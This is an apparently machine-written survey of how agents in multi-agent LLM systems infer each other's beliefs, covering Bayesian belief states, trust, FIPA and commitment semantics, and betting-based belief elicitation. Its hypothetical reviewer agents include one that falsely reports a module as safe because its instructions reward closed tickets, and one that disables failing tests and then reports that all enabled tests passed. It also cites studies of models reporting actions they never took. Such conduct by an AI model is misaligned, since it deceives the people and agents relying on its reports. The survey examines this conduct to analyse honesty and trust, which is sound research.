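# Judging what another agent believes from its messages

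## What one agent can observe of another

In a multi-agent system, several programs work on connected tasks and coordinate by sending one another messages. Each sees what the others say and part of what they do, and has to infer what they believe. For example, a coding agent that maintains a company's payment service might ask another company's agent to review a new module and receive the reply "the module is safe to deploy". The coding agent can release the module, run its own checks or ask for more detail. The sensible choice depends on how much it can learn from the reply about the module, and therefore about the agent that wrote it.

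An agent is a program that perceives, decides and acts. Most current agents consist of a language model with instructions, a memory and tools such as a code runner. An output is anything an agent produces that others could observe, such as a vote, a tool call or a stated probability. A message is an output that one agent, the sender, addresses to another, the receiver, which must interpret it. An agent's belief state is its estimate of the state of the world. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) separates messages from belief states in its formal model of an agent. In this model, an internal belief state guides the agent's reasoning, tool use and memory. In a multi-agent system, the agent also broadcasts messages to its neighbours, which receive the messages but not the belief state.

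### The textbook belief state

In the theory of planning under uncertainty, an agent's belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything the agent has done and observed. The agent cannot see the actual state, which may change from one step to the next, and its observations give only imperfect information about it. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes how the agent updates its belief state in two steps. In the prediction step, the agent adjusts its old probabilities for how the state may have changed. In the correction step, it applies Bayes' rule: it multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the new observation in that state, then rescales the results to sum to one.

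Suppose the reviewing agent distinguishes only two states, "sound" and "faulty", and starts with a probability of 0.9 that the module is sound. A developer then merges a late change. Such changes break a sound module one time in ten and never repair a faulty one, so prediction lowers "sound" to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and raises "faulty" to 0.19. The test suite now runs and passes. A sound module passes it 95% of the time and a faulty one 30% of the time, which gives:

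P(sound | pass) = (0.95 × 0.81) / (0.95 × 0.81 + 0.30 × 0.19) ≈ 0.93

An agent that skipped the prediction step would arrive at 0.97 and so put the risk of a fault at 3% instead of 7%.

An agent that has this distribution doesn't need the rest of its history to choose its next action. Two agents with the same distribution and the same goals have the same best action, even if they reached that distribution in different ways. A message conveys much less information than the distribution. A reviewer at 0.93 and a reviewer at 0.70 could both sincerely write "safe to deploy" if they differ in how much risk they call safe, so the receiver still has to guess the sender's threshold.

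A language-model agent usually has no variable that stores the 0.93. It reads a growing log of instructions, past actions and observations, and produces its next action from that text. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that a Bayesian agent would accumulate probability instead of text. On every call, the model must use the raw log to recover whatever estimate it acts on. Two logs that support the same distribution can also lead to different actions because they differ in wording or order. A reviewer might recommend release after reading that the unit tests passed and then that the security scan passed, but hold back after reading the same results in reverse order.

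Their remedy is a separate module that computes the distribution and shows the model only that. They tested it on the Tiger problem, a standard puzzle about which door hides a tiger, and on a simulated network attack. In both, the module improved the agent's returns, consistency and calibration (how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies) compared with baselines that included a model describing its uncertainty in words. However, the module needs a list of states and their probabilities in advance, which a reviewer of unfamiliar code seldom has.

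Memory can make an agent's uncertainty even harder to observe. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that meets repeated timeouts when it calls an outside service. The agent stores the conclusion that the service has failed and discards the alternative, a temporary limit on requests. It then avoids the service, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the entry. A receiver that asks about the service is told without qualification that it has failed, and further questions can't recover the doubt because no record of it remains.

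Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that belief, intent, truthfulness and obedience to instructions overlap in the same internal features of a language model, so the same sentence can come from different intents. They use "belief" as an engineering term for evidence-based commitments that guide later action, and do not claim that models believe as people do. In this sense, a model's belief state is whatever plays that role in producing its outputs, though philosophers dispute whether it amounts to belief.

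### From message to belief, and from belief to the world

A receiver that accepts "the module is safe to deploy" infers that the sender wrote the sentence because the sender believes it, and that the sender believes it because it is true. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* describes accepting testimony as a "dual explanatory inference" of this kind.

Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, put the same two steps into logic for artificial agents. Let p stand for "the module is safe". Then the receiver can hold any of these beliefs about the sender:

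- Trust in sincerity: if the sender tells me p, the sender believes p.
- Trust in competence: if the sender believes p, then p is true.
- Trust in validity: if the sender tells me p, then p is true.

Sincerity and competence together imply validity. Each form of trust concerns a particular proposition, so a coding agent may trust the reviewer about memory leaks but distrust it about currency conversion.

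Competence without sincerity is of little use to a receiver. Amgoud and Demolombe give the example of a patient who thinks the doctor is an expert on cancer but suspects the doctor of wanting to spare patients bad news. If the doctor says there is no cancer, the patient does not believe it. Validity can hold even when the sender's own belief plays no part, as when a doctor passes on a reliable assistant's diagnosis. Similarly, if a reviewing agent forwards the verdict of a good security scanner, the receiver can depend on the message but cannot tell from it what the agent itself believes.

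Silence can also carry information, under different conditions. If a guard's job is to warn residents when the lift breaks down, residents who hear no warning infer that the lift works. To infer this, they must trust the guard to notice a fault and report it. A coding agent that reads a review without warnings relies on the same two assumptions.

When a reviewer is usually but not always sincere and correct, the probability that it believes its message can differ from the probability that the message is true. Suppose 95% of the reviewer's "safe" messages match what it believes, and that when they do, the belief is correct 93% of the time. The chance that a given message is both sincere and true is 0.95 × 0.93, or about 0.88. Insincere messages can also be true by accident, and if half of them are, the chance that a given message is true is about 0.91. A receiver needs the 0.91 to decide whether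 to release the module, and the 0.95 to predict what the reviewer will do next.

Either inference can also fail while the other holds. Suppose the reviewer ran every test and all passed, but none covered payments that cross midnight at the end of a month, and the module fails in production. The message was false, but the reviewer made an honest error. Now suppose the tests failed and the reviewer believed the module was faulty, but wrote "safe" because its instructions reward closed tickets. If the failures came from a badly configured test server and the module works, the message was insincere but true.

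Augustine, in *On Lying*, held that a person can say something false without lying and can lie while saying something true, because lying depends on the speaker's mind, not on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates the second case with Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner, trying to mislead his guards, tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there.

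A coding agent that sees only the message and the module's later performance would rate the insincere reviewer above the one that made an honest mistake. It would also choose the wrong fix. An honest error calls for better evidence or better judgement. *Inferring and Explaining* distinguishes a speaker who lacks access to the facts from one who has them but misreads them through poor training or bias. More tests won't help if the sender's instructions reward it for writing "safe" whatever the tests show. A reviewer can also mislead its reader with a statement it believes, for example by disabling the failing tests and then reporting that all enabled tests passed.

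Researchers who measure honesty in language models also distinguish between what a model says, what it believes, and what is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, undeluded if it believes only what is true, and truthful if it states only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but a system can be truthful without being either. Judging whether a system is honest or undeluded requires knowing what it believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that the concept of honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model believes to be true.

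### Who can see what

How much an observer can learn about a sender's belief depends on the observer's access. The observer may be a peer (another agent in the system), an operator (the party that deploys an agent), or a developer (the company that trained the agent's model). The table is ordered from least access to most.

| What the observer sees | What it consists of | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
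| Messages | Text and data addressed to other agents | Peers and the operator |
| Actions | Commits, payments, votes and other changes to the environment | Peers, where the environment is shared; the operator more fully |
| Answers to private questions | Replies to separate questions, hidden from all peers | The operator, or a researcher running the system |
| Reasoning text | What the model writes for itself before it answers | The developer; the operator only if it runs the model itself |
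| Activations | The numbers inside the network during a run | Whoever runs the model |
| Program or weights | Code, instructions and trained parameters, which allow new runs on any input | The operator for code and instructions; the developer for weights |

The reviewer and the coding agent belong to an open multi-agent system, one that agents from different builders can join without a shared design or owner. Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for such systems that Google introduced in 2025, adopts this limited view as a principle called "opaque execution": agents cooperate using declared capabilities and exchanged information, and need not share their thoughts, plans or tools. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for builders, reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. An agent that delegates work under A2A receives a card describing the other agent, a task number, updates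 on the task's state, and the resulting messages and files. The remote agent reports the task's state itself, so a "completed" status is also a message from that agent.

*A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the A2A protocol, notes that each agent writes its own card, that the card is the sole basis for trust in everything that follows, and that signing it is optional. A signature would show who wrote the card, but not whether the agent has the skills listed there.

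The coding agent sees the reply, the review file and any changes the reviewer made in a shared repository. It cannot see whether the tests ran, because they would have run inside the reviewer's own process. It can learn somewhat more about the reviewer through repeated interaction. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) formally models agents that have no direct access to their peers' capabilities but can partly observe those capabilities by interacting.

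The coding agent could also ask the reviewer a follow-up question, such as how probable it thinks a fault is, but the answer would be another message to the coding agent, which has a stake in it. The reviewer's operator can instead put the question to the same model, with the same history, in a separate call and hide the reply from all other agents. That private answer is still an output, but the reviewer does not produce it for the coding agent to read.

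Operators cannot always read a model's full reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Operators can request a summary written by a different model, but current models omit it by default. Operators also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they cannot read, to return unchanged on the next turn. OpenAI's interface likewise does not return the reasoning text of its hosted models. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and people who run one themselves have access to its full reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* is a guide for them.

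Anyone who runs a model's weights can record its activations, but a peer agent could do little with them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) reports that no known technique lets one language model inspect and interpret another's internal computation. It adds that a coordinating agent cannot take in everything its subordinates see if its context window is no larger than theirs. So some of the coding agent's difficulty would remain even if one company owned both agents.

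### Five views and three questions

With messages and some actions to go on, what should the coding agent make of the reply? Five views give different answers.

- On the commitment view, a message creates a public obligation that an observer can check, and the receiver should hold the sender to it without asking about belief, which older agent languages had built into the meaning of a message.
- The interpretive view takes belief to be whatever best explains an agent's outputs across many situations, so that a receiver can infer it from enough of them.
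- The strategic view treats a message as a move by a sender with interests, informative only so far as the sender gains from informing the receiver.
- Supporters of inspection hold that outputs are too weak a guide, and would read the agent's activations or have it keep an explicit record of its beliefs.
- The track-record view sets the single message aside and asks how often the sender's earlier claims proved correct.

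They disagree on three questions, all of which researchers can investigate. How far do an agent's public messages differ from the answers it gives in private? Do agents judge one another correctly, or do they mistake confidence and agreement for knowledge? When is a message enough to act on, given the harm a wrong release would do and the effort another check would take?

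## The case for judging messages as public commitments

When a reviewer tells a coding agent that "the module is safe to deploy," the agent can treat the reviewer as having vouched for the module and being obliged to answer for it if it fails, whatever the reviewer believes. Researchers came to this view after the designers of agent communication languages tried the opposite in the 1990s. The designers included the sender's beliefs in the definition of each message, so that a receiver could infer those beliefs from the message.

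### Messages defined by what the sender believes

The designers of agent languages borrowed from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a kind of action. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) gives the example of a referee, who changes the state of the game by saying "foul", while a player who shouts the same word does not. Agent languages therefore give each message a type, such as "tell" or "request", as well as content.

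KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came out of a US defence research programme that began in the late 1980s. Its message types had no formal definitions, and its users developed dialects that other agents misread. Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* defined the message types in terms of belief, knowledge, desire and intention. For agent A to tell agent B that X, A must believe X and know that B wants A's view of it. Once the exchange is complete, B knows that A believes X but is free to disagree.

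Arcol, which France Télécom developed for a system that conversed with human users, asked more of its agents: they had to be sincere and cooperative. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* put it forward as a standard to the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a non-profit association of companies and universities. The standard that FIPA (2002) eventually issued follows Arcol's model closely and defines 22 types of message. A reviewer reporting on a module would use the type "inform", which has this definition:

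⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩
Feasibility preconditions: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
Rational effect: Bⱼφ

Here i is the sender, j the receiver and φ the content. The preconditions must hold before i can send the message, and the rational effect is what i hopes to achieve by sending it. Applied to the reviewer's message, the parts mean:

- Bᵢφ: the reviewer believes that the module is safe. This is the sincerity condition.
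- ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ): the reviewer does not think that the coding agent already has a view. Bifⱼφ means that j believes φ or believes its opposite, and Uifⱼφ that j is unsure but leans one way. The reviewer need not investigate what the coding agent thinks.
- Bⱼφ: the coding agent comes to believe that the module is safe. The reviewer must intend this. The intention does not appear in the formula, because a general rule elsewhere in the standard covers it: an agent that intends to send a message also intends the message's effect.

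The reviewer should send a "confirm" message instead if it thinks the coding agent is unsure, and a "disconfirm" message if it thinks the coding agent believes the opposite.

FIPA's definition then allows the receiver to infer the sender's beliefs from the message. A coding agent that receives an "inform" may conclude that the reviewer believes the module is safe and wants the coding agent to believe it too. Whether the coding agent believes it depends on its trust in the reviewer's sincerity and reliability, so the receiver still has to judge sincerity even though the standard permits the inference. A footnote accepts that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, and places these cases outside the standard's scope.

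### Why nobody could enforce the sincerity condition

*A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* builds on an objection that its author, Singh, had raised in 1998. A standard exists so that agents from different builders can work together. When an exchange breaks down, the parties need to find out which agent broke the rules, so a useful standard must include a test of compliance. In an open system, the agents are autonomous, so nobody can require them to be sincere. Their designs are also unknown, so nobody can assume that they store beliefs in any particular way. An outside test can use only their messages and actions, which are not enough to determine what an agent believed when it sent a message. Without a test, nobody can enforce the rule that senders must believe what they say.

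The standard's example of "inform" is an agent that tells another that it is raining. Suppose an inspector has the sender's code and wants to check whether the sender believes this, as the standard requires. The inspector could require the word "raining" to appear in a data structure called "beliefs". Most working agents have no such structure, so by this criterion they would believe nothing. Two agents with identical entries could also behave differently because the rest of their code differs. Without the criterion, anyone could attribute any belief to the agent. Compliance would then depend on the documentation, and a builder could comply by adding a comment that the program is correct.

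The FIPA standard is little help to the inspector. It allows an agent to be a simple Java program whose goals and intentions are only implicit in its programming assumptions. FIPA also acknowledged that it had not solved how to test whether an agent conforms, and left this to later work.

The conditions also rule out messages that agents need. Suppose a buyer and a seller have finished haggling, and the buyer writes "so the price is $5" to close the deal. The buyer thinks the seller already accepts this price, so it can't send an "inform". It also can't send a "confirm", because the seller is sure of the price, or a "disconfirm", because the seller is not mistaken. Yet the message is useful because it puts the agreed price on record.

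Programmers largely ignored FIPA's definitions of what messages mean. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011) report in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* that JADE, a popular Java framework for building agents, offers FIPA's message types but not their meanings. They suspect that definitions based on mental states were too hard to implement. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* describes an extension intended to add the missing meanings.

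### A definition of knowledge that a program can satisfy

Singh's objection combines two difficulties. Peers cannot look inside one another, and an inspector who can look inside has no rule for reading beliefs off the code. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, supplies such a rule, taken from the theory of distributed computing:

1. An agent's local state consists of the point its program has reached and the current values of its variables.
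2. A global state is the combination of all the agents' local states.
3. An agent cannot tell two global states apart if its own local state is the same in both.
4. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every global state that it cannot tell apart from the present one.

In Wooldridge's language, an agent may send "inform φ" only if it knows φ in this sense. In the worked example, an agent's eight-line program sets a variable x to 5 and commits the agent not to announce that x exceeds 6 until x equals 7. The program then adds one to x until x exceeds 6, and the agent makes the announcement. At that point the agent's memory contains x = 7, so x exceeds 6 in every global state the agent cannot tell apart from the current one, and the message conforms to the rule.

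Suppose the reviewer can see only the test results, and a module can pass the tests despite having a fault that appears at the end of the month. After a pass, the reviewer's local state is the same whether or not the module has that fault. The reviewer knows that the tests passed but not that the module is safe, so it may send "all tests passed" but not "safe to deploy".

This rule requires an agent to know what it says, which is stricter than requiring it to believe it. An agent knows something only if it is true in every state the agent cannot tell apart from the present one. The present state is always one of these, so anything the agent knows is true, and an honest mistake breaks the rule just as a lie does. FIPA's logic allows agents to have false beliefs. A reviewer that assigns a probability of 0.93 to a module being sound does not know that it is sound, however careful its reasoning.

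The rule gives a belief-like term a precise meaning, but applying it requires the program text, which a peer in an open system doesn't have. Even an operator with full access to a language-model agent would need a proof covering its instructions, code and weights together. Wooldridge calls the proof for the eight-line program straightforward but somewhat lengthy, and a language model has billions of parameters.

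*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) takes a similar approach for agents written in AgentSpeak. An AgentSpeak program stores its beliefs as an explicit set of facts, so the paper can specify how each incoming message changes that set. The definitions formally apply only to AgentSpeak agents. They don't cover the paper's example of old software inside a wrapper that lets it exchange messages with agents, because nobody has defined when such software believes anything. Much the same is true of a language model connected to other agents through a protocol.

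### Following a commitment from offer to breach

Singh's own solution does not require access to the program. At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder had in mind, and a click on "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge to the buyer's card. Messages between agents can work the same way if the community that uses them agrees on what each message commits its sender to.

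In a commitment, one agent (the debtor) owes it to another (the creditor) to bring something about (the content) if a condition holds. Most commitments also have a deadline. Suppose that at 9:00 on Monday the reviewing agent offers the coding agent a test report by noon on Tuesday for $20, due within a day of delivery. The offer is open until noon on Monday. The table shows the exchange.

| Event | What the reviewer owes | What the coding agent owes |
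|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00: the reviewer makes the offer | A report by Tuesday noon, if the coding agent accepts in time (conditional) | Nothing |
| Monday 11:00: the coding agent accepts | A report by Tuesday noon (in force) | $20, if the report arrives in time (conditional) |
| Tuesday 10:00: the report arrives | Nothing more (discharged) | $20 by Wednesday 10:00 (in force) |
| Wednesday 10:00: no payment has arrived | Nothing more | $20, now overdue (violated) |

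If the offer had not been accepted by Monday noon, it would have lapsed and nobody would have broken a commitment. If the reviewer had not delivered its report by Tuesday noon, it would have broken its commitment and the coding agent would have owed nothing. The coding agent could also have released the reviewer from that commitment.

An observer with the messages, a clock and the payment record can fill in every cell without knowing whether the coding agent ever meant to pay. Chopra and colleagues' 2025 collection of tools includes Cupid, which turns definitions of commitments into queries on a database of messages, so a program can fill in the cells.

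Two agents' records can still disagree, because messages take time to arrive. If the coding agent accepts at 11:59 and the message arrives at 12:01, the coding agent may expect a report while the reviewer thinks the offer has lapsed. The agents need to agree in advance on a rule, for example that the time of sending counts.

Singh also analyses factual statements as commitments, and, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, divides "inform" into three. When the reviewer tells the coding agent that the module is safe, it commits to the coding agent that this is true and that it believes it, and to the whole group that it has good reason to know. Others can challenge the claim of belief, for instance if the reviewer told another agent at about the same time that the module was faulty. Singh accepts that agents in open systems generally cannot tell whether a sender is sincere. In practice,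 they can enforce only the other two commitments, by testing the module and asking for the test logs.

Many specialists came to share this position. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* was written by nine researchers who disagreed about much else but agreed that the meaning of messages in open systems must rest on social concepts instead of mental ones, and that FIPA's definitions do not suit such systems.

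### What a commitment tells the receiver in advance

Suppose the coding agent releases the module and it fails at the end of the month. The record shows that the reviewer vouched for it, so the coding agent's operator knows whom to hold responsible. The record was much less useful when the coding agent had to decide whether to release the module, because a reviewer at 0.93 and one at 0.70 would have made the same commitment. To learn more from the commitment, the coding agent needs a reason to expect this reviewer to keep its commitments, such as penalties for breach or a history of correct claims.

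Dignum, one of the nine researchers behind Chopra and colleagues' 2011 paper, also objects that the link between an agent's commitments and its behaviour is undefined unless an institution regulates that behaviour. Chopra replies that commitments were never meant to predict behaviour, and that they define what others may expect of an agent and make it possible to establish that the agent fell short. This defends commitments as a basis for standards, but a receiver that must act now still has no estimate of the risk that the agent will fall short.

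A reviewer who says a module is safe when it is not has broken a commitment, whether the message was an honest mistake or a lie. An operator can assign liability from the broken commitment alone, but cannot tell from it which remedy the reviewer needs.

An observer can sometimes detect a problem with a promise before its deadline. In Wooldridge's language, an agent may promise an action only if it knows that it will perform it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checks a weaker condition, whether anything in the agent's tools or runtime could carry out the promised action. An agent without a scheduler that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" is making an empty promise, because it will not run again until the user sends another message.

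Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests of this kind to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about their runtime, 45.9% of their responses made an empty promise or reported an action that had not happened. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, was 4.4%. A short statement of what the runtime could do nearly halved the open-weight models' failures where no tool could help, but made no difference where they had a scheduler. Every model sometimes promised an action without calling the tool that would have performed it.

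The creditor in these tests was a human user. A peer agent would find the check harder because it requires an accurate list of the sender's tools, and under A2A the peer has only the card the sender wrote about itself.

The claim that a payment module is "safe to deploy" may never be settled. One failed payment would disprove it, but it could never be proved, however many payments succeeded. If the coding agent never releases the module, there will be no evidence either way. Singh holds that others can verify or falsify a commitment to a fact by challenging the fact, but this assumes that they have some way to examine it. The coding agent should therefore ask for narrower claims that it can check. It can check "all 212 tests pass on this version" by rerunning the tests. It can't immediately check a claim that no payment will fail in the first 30 days, but both parties can settle it when the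 30 days end.

Jones and Artikis, also among the nine researchers, doubt that a factual statement is a commitment. They compare it to saying that the meat ought to be ready because it has been in the oven for 90 minutes. "Ought" here describes what happens when things work as they should, and nobody has taken on an obligation. On this account, commitments explain promises and orders, while statements depend on a convention that makes them reliable signs of the facts. Singh answers that his critics consider only practical commitments to do something, and overlook dialectical commitments to stand by a claim. If the module fails, a reviewer that only gave the coding agent a normally reliable sign may owe it nothing.

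### What current protocols provide

Most current protocols give messages neither FIPA's kind of meaning nor Singh's. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 18 protocols, including A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools and data. They found strong support for delivering messages and defining their format, but little for clarifying or verifying what a message means. For example, an agent can receive a correctly formatted request to book a flight to Springfield but have no built-in way to ask which Springfield. Developers handle such problems in prompts and custom code, which differ between systems.

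*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) likewise concludes that A2A and MCP standardise a message's structure but not its meaning. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) locates the meaning inside the language models, where others cannot verify it. This brings back the private meanings that Singh objected to, without even a formal statement of what the sender should believe.

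A2A comes closest to a record of commitments. According to *The Civilization Framework* (2026), it tracks each task through eight states and supports signed credentials, which help identify a debtor. A "completed" status resembles a discharged commitment, but it is self-reported, and the other party cannot learn from the label alone what would count as a breach.

Some researchers are trying to bring commitments back. In *G2CP* (2026), agents exchange operations on a shared graph instead of free text, so both sides refer to the same items. The design is meant to preserve the guarantees of commitment-based languages. Programmers can use Azorus, one of Chopra and colleagues' 2025 tools, to write agents that check the state of their commitments before they act, though Azorus is still an early version.

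*The Civilization Framework* points out that even the most advanced earlier work covers only commitments between agents. An agent is a poor debtor because its operator can delete it or replace it under a new name. A coding agent that relies on the message "safe to deploy" also needs to know which person or company will bear the cost if the claim is false.

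## The case for inferring belief from many outputs

Before the coding agent releases the payment module, it needs an estimate of the risk, which a record of who vouched for the module doesn't provide. On the interpretive view, the coding agent can work out what the reviewer believes given enough of the reviewer's outputs. "Safe to deploy" is consistent with many beliefs, but the coding agent can rule some of them out once it also knows what the reviewer recommends when a failure would be expensive and how the reviewer answers related questions about the same module.

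### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. An observer can reason from its physical make-up, as a cook does who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner. An observer can also rely on its design, and expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Where neither is practical, the observer can adopt what Dennett calls the intentional stance:

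1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

By default, the observer assumes that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its goals and available from its experience. For example, if a reviewer has read a log with 12 failed tests, the observer assumes it believes that 12 tests failed. A false belief needs an explanation of how the agent came to hold it, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. The reviewer may wrongly believe that the module handles month ends because it correctly read an inaccurate comment to that effect.

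People who disagree about the nature of belief could all use this method. Dennett also claims that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the method reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes a similar definition from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the hypothesis must offer a simpler explanation and must predict accurately across a wide range of circumstances, including hypothetical ones. On these definitions, if 0.93 predicts everything the reviewer would do about the module better than any other number, then 0.93 is the reviewer's belief, and there is no further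 fact about what it believes.

Dennett insists that belief is still objective, although an observer can detect it only by using the strategy. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which he contrasts an Earthling, who predicts people from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who charts every physical path but can't explain the Earthling's success. Other statements of the view are less firm about whether beliefs are real. The critics Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's 1987 sketch of a consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, though talk of them is indispensable in practice. A receiver would make the same predictions whether or not beliefs strictly exist.

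People who look for beliefs inside a model also need evidence from its behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four standards for calling an internal state a belief, one of which is that the state helps to generate the system's output. Opponents of inferring belief from outputs think of belief as an internal state that an outsider can only guess at. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider one such position, representationalism, alongside interpretationism.

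Another objection is that the definition counts too many things as having beliefs. Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough. However, anyone who knows the thermostat's setting can predict when it will do this equally well without mentioning belief. Attributing a belief to a language model is informative only if it improves predictions of the model's behavior, and researchers can test whether it does.

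### Why one choice cannot reveal a belief

Actions depend on desires as well as beliefs. In a formula that Goldstein and Levinstein quote, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. An observer of a single action therefore has one piece of evidence about two unknowns, what the agent believes and what it wants.

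Suppose the reviewer gains B if it recommends release and the module works, loses C if it recommends release and the module fails, and gets nothing if it holds back. If it gives the module a probability p of being sound, recommending release pays on average when:

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C)

A reviewer that stands to gain 7 if a released module works and lose 3 if it is faulty recommends release when it believes the probability that the module works is above 0.3, so it recommends release at 0.4. A reviewer that stands to gain 1 and lose 3 has a threshold of 0.75, so it recommends release at 0.8. Both write "safe to deploy", although the first thinks the module is probably faulty.

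The coding agent can tell the two reviewers apart by changing the stakes. Suppose both reviewers care only about points, and the coding agent offers each five bets that the module is sound.

| Points won if sound | Points lost if faulty | Threshold | Reviewer at 0.4 | Reviewer at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Declines | Accepts |
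| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | Declines | Accepts |
| 1 | 9 | 0.90 | Declines | Declines |

The answers place one belief between 0.33 and 0.50 and the other between 0.75 and 0.90. More bets would narrow both ranges.

This works only if the reviewers mind losing a point as much as they like winning one. A belief of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, six times the odds at a belief of 0.4. A reviewer at 0.8 that minds losing a point six times as much as it likes winning one will therefore make the same choices as a reviewer at 0.4 that weighs the two equally, however many bets the coding agent offers. To tell them apart, the coding agent could offer bets on something whose probability everyone knows. If a reviewer declines a bet on a fair coin that would win it five points or lose it one, the coding agent can see how much it dislikes losses and correct for that.

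Language models often fail to adopt the stakes a prompt sets. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models abstain from questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence was often informative, but they kept answering when penalties were high, and lost much more than if they had abstained whenever their stated confidence was too low to justify answering. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) infers models' preferences from their stated beliefs and decisions together. When users specified other preferences, the models tended to revert to their own.

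A model's preferences can also change with the prompt. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles, then gave them concrete cases. GPT-4.1's rate of following a principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general question and the cases. Some of this variation is reasonable. In one pair of cases, an autonomous car could save five pedestrians by killing one person in one case and two in the other, and an agent can consistently treat those differently.

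Bets can be informative even when models don't bet optimally. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models staked an invented currency on their predictions at even odds. Predictions with stakes of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for stakes under 1,000. A model that maximised its expected winnings would have staked the maximum on every prediction it thought more likely right than wrong, so its stakes would not have shown how confident it was.

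### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretive view into an experiment. If a model has a belief about a case, one number should predict how it answers many different questions about that case. They tested nine models, ranging from the small open-weight Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of uncertainty:

- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease;
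- whether a named player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles, given a transcript of a game between language models;
- whether the average outcome of a social science experiment was higher in condition A than in condition B.

Each domain had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, one for a number, one for a rating on a five-point scale, and one for a choice between five probability ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 set the stakes in three equivalent ways, at four levels each. At the 10% level, for example, one prompt told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another offered a bet that won 9 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 otherwise. In the third, missing an ill patient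 was 9 times as bad as screening a healthy one.

The statistical model gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the language model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no prompt j, it assumes:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here aⱼ = 1 means the language model takes the action, and the logit of a probability p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The coefficient βⱼ sets how sharply choices respond to belief. The switching point, the belief at which the language model is equally likely to act or not, is −αⱼ/βⱼ converted from log-odds to a probability.

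With α = −2.2 and β = 2, for example, the switching point is 0.75. A reviewer at 0.93 would recommend release about 95% of the time, and a reviewer at 0.70 about 38%. With α = −11 and β = 10, the switching point is the same, but the figures become almost 100% and about 7%, which is close to a strict threshold. In a separate equation, the number that the language model states equals z plus noise that averages zero. This fixes the scale of z.

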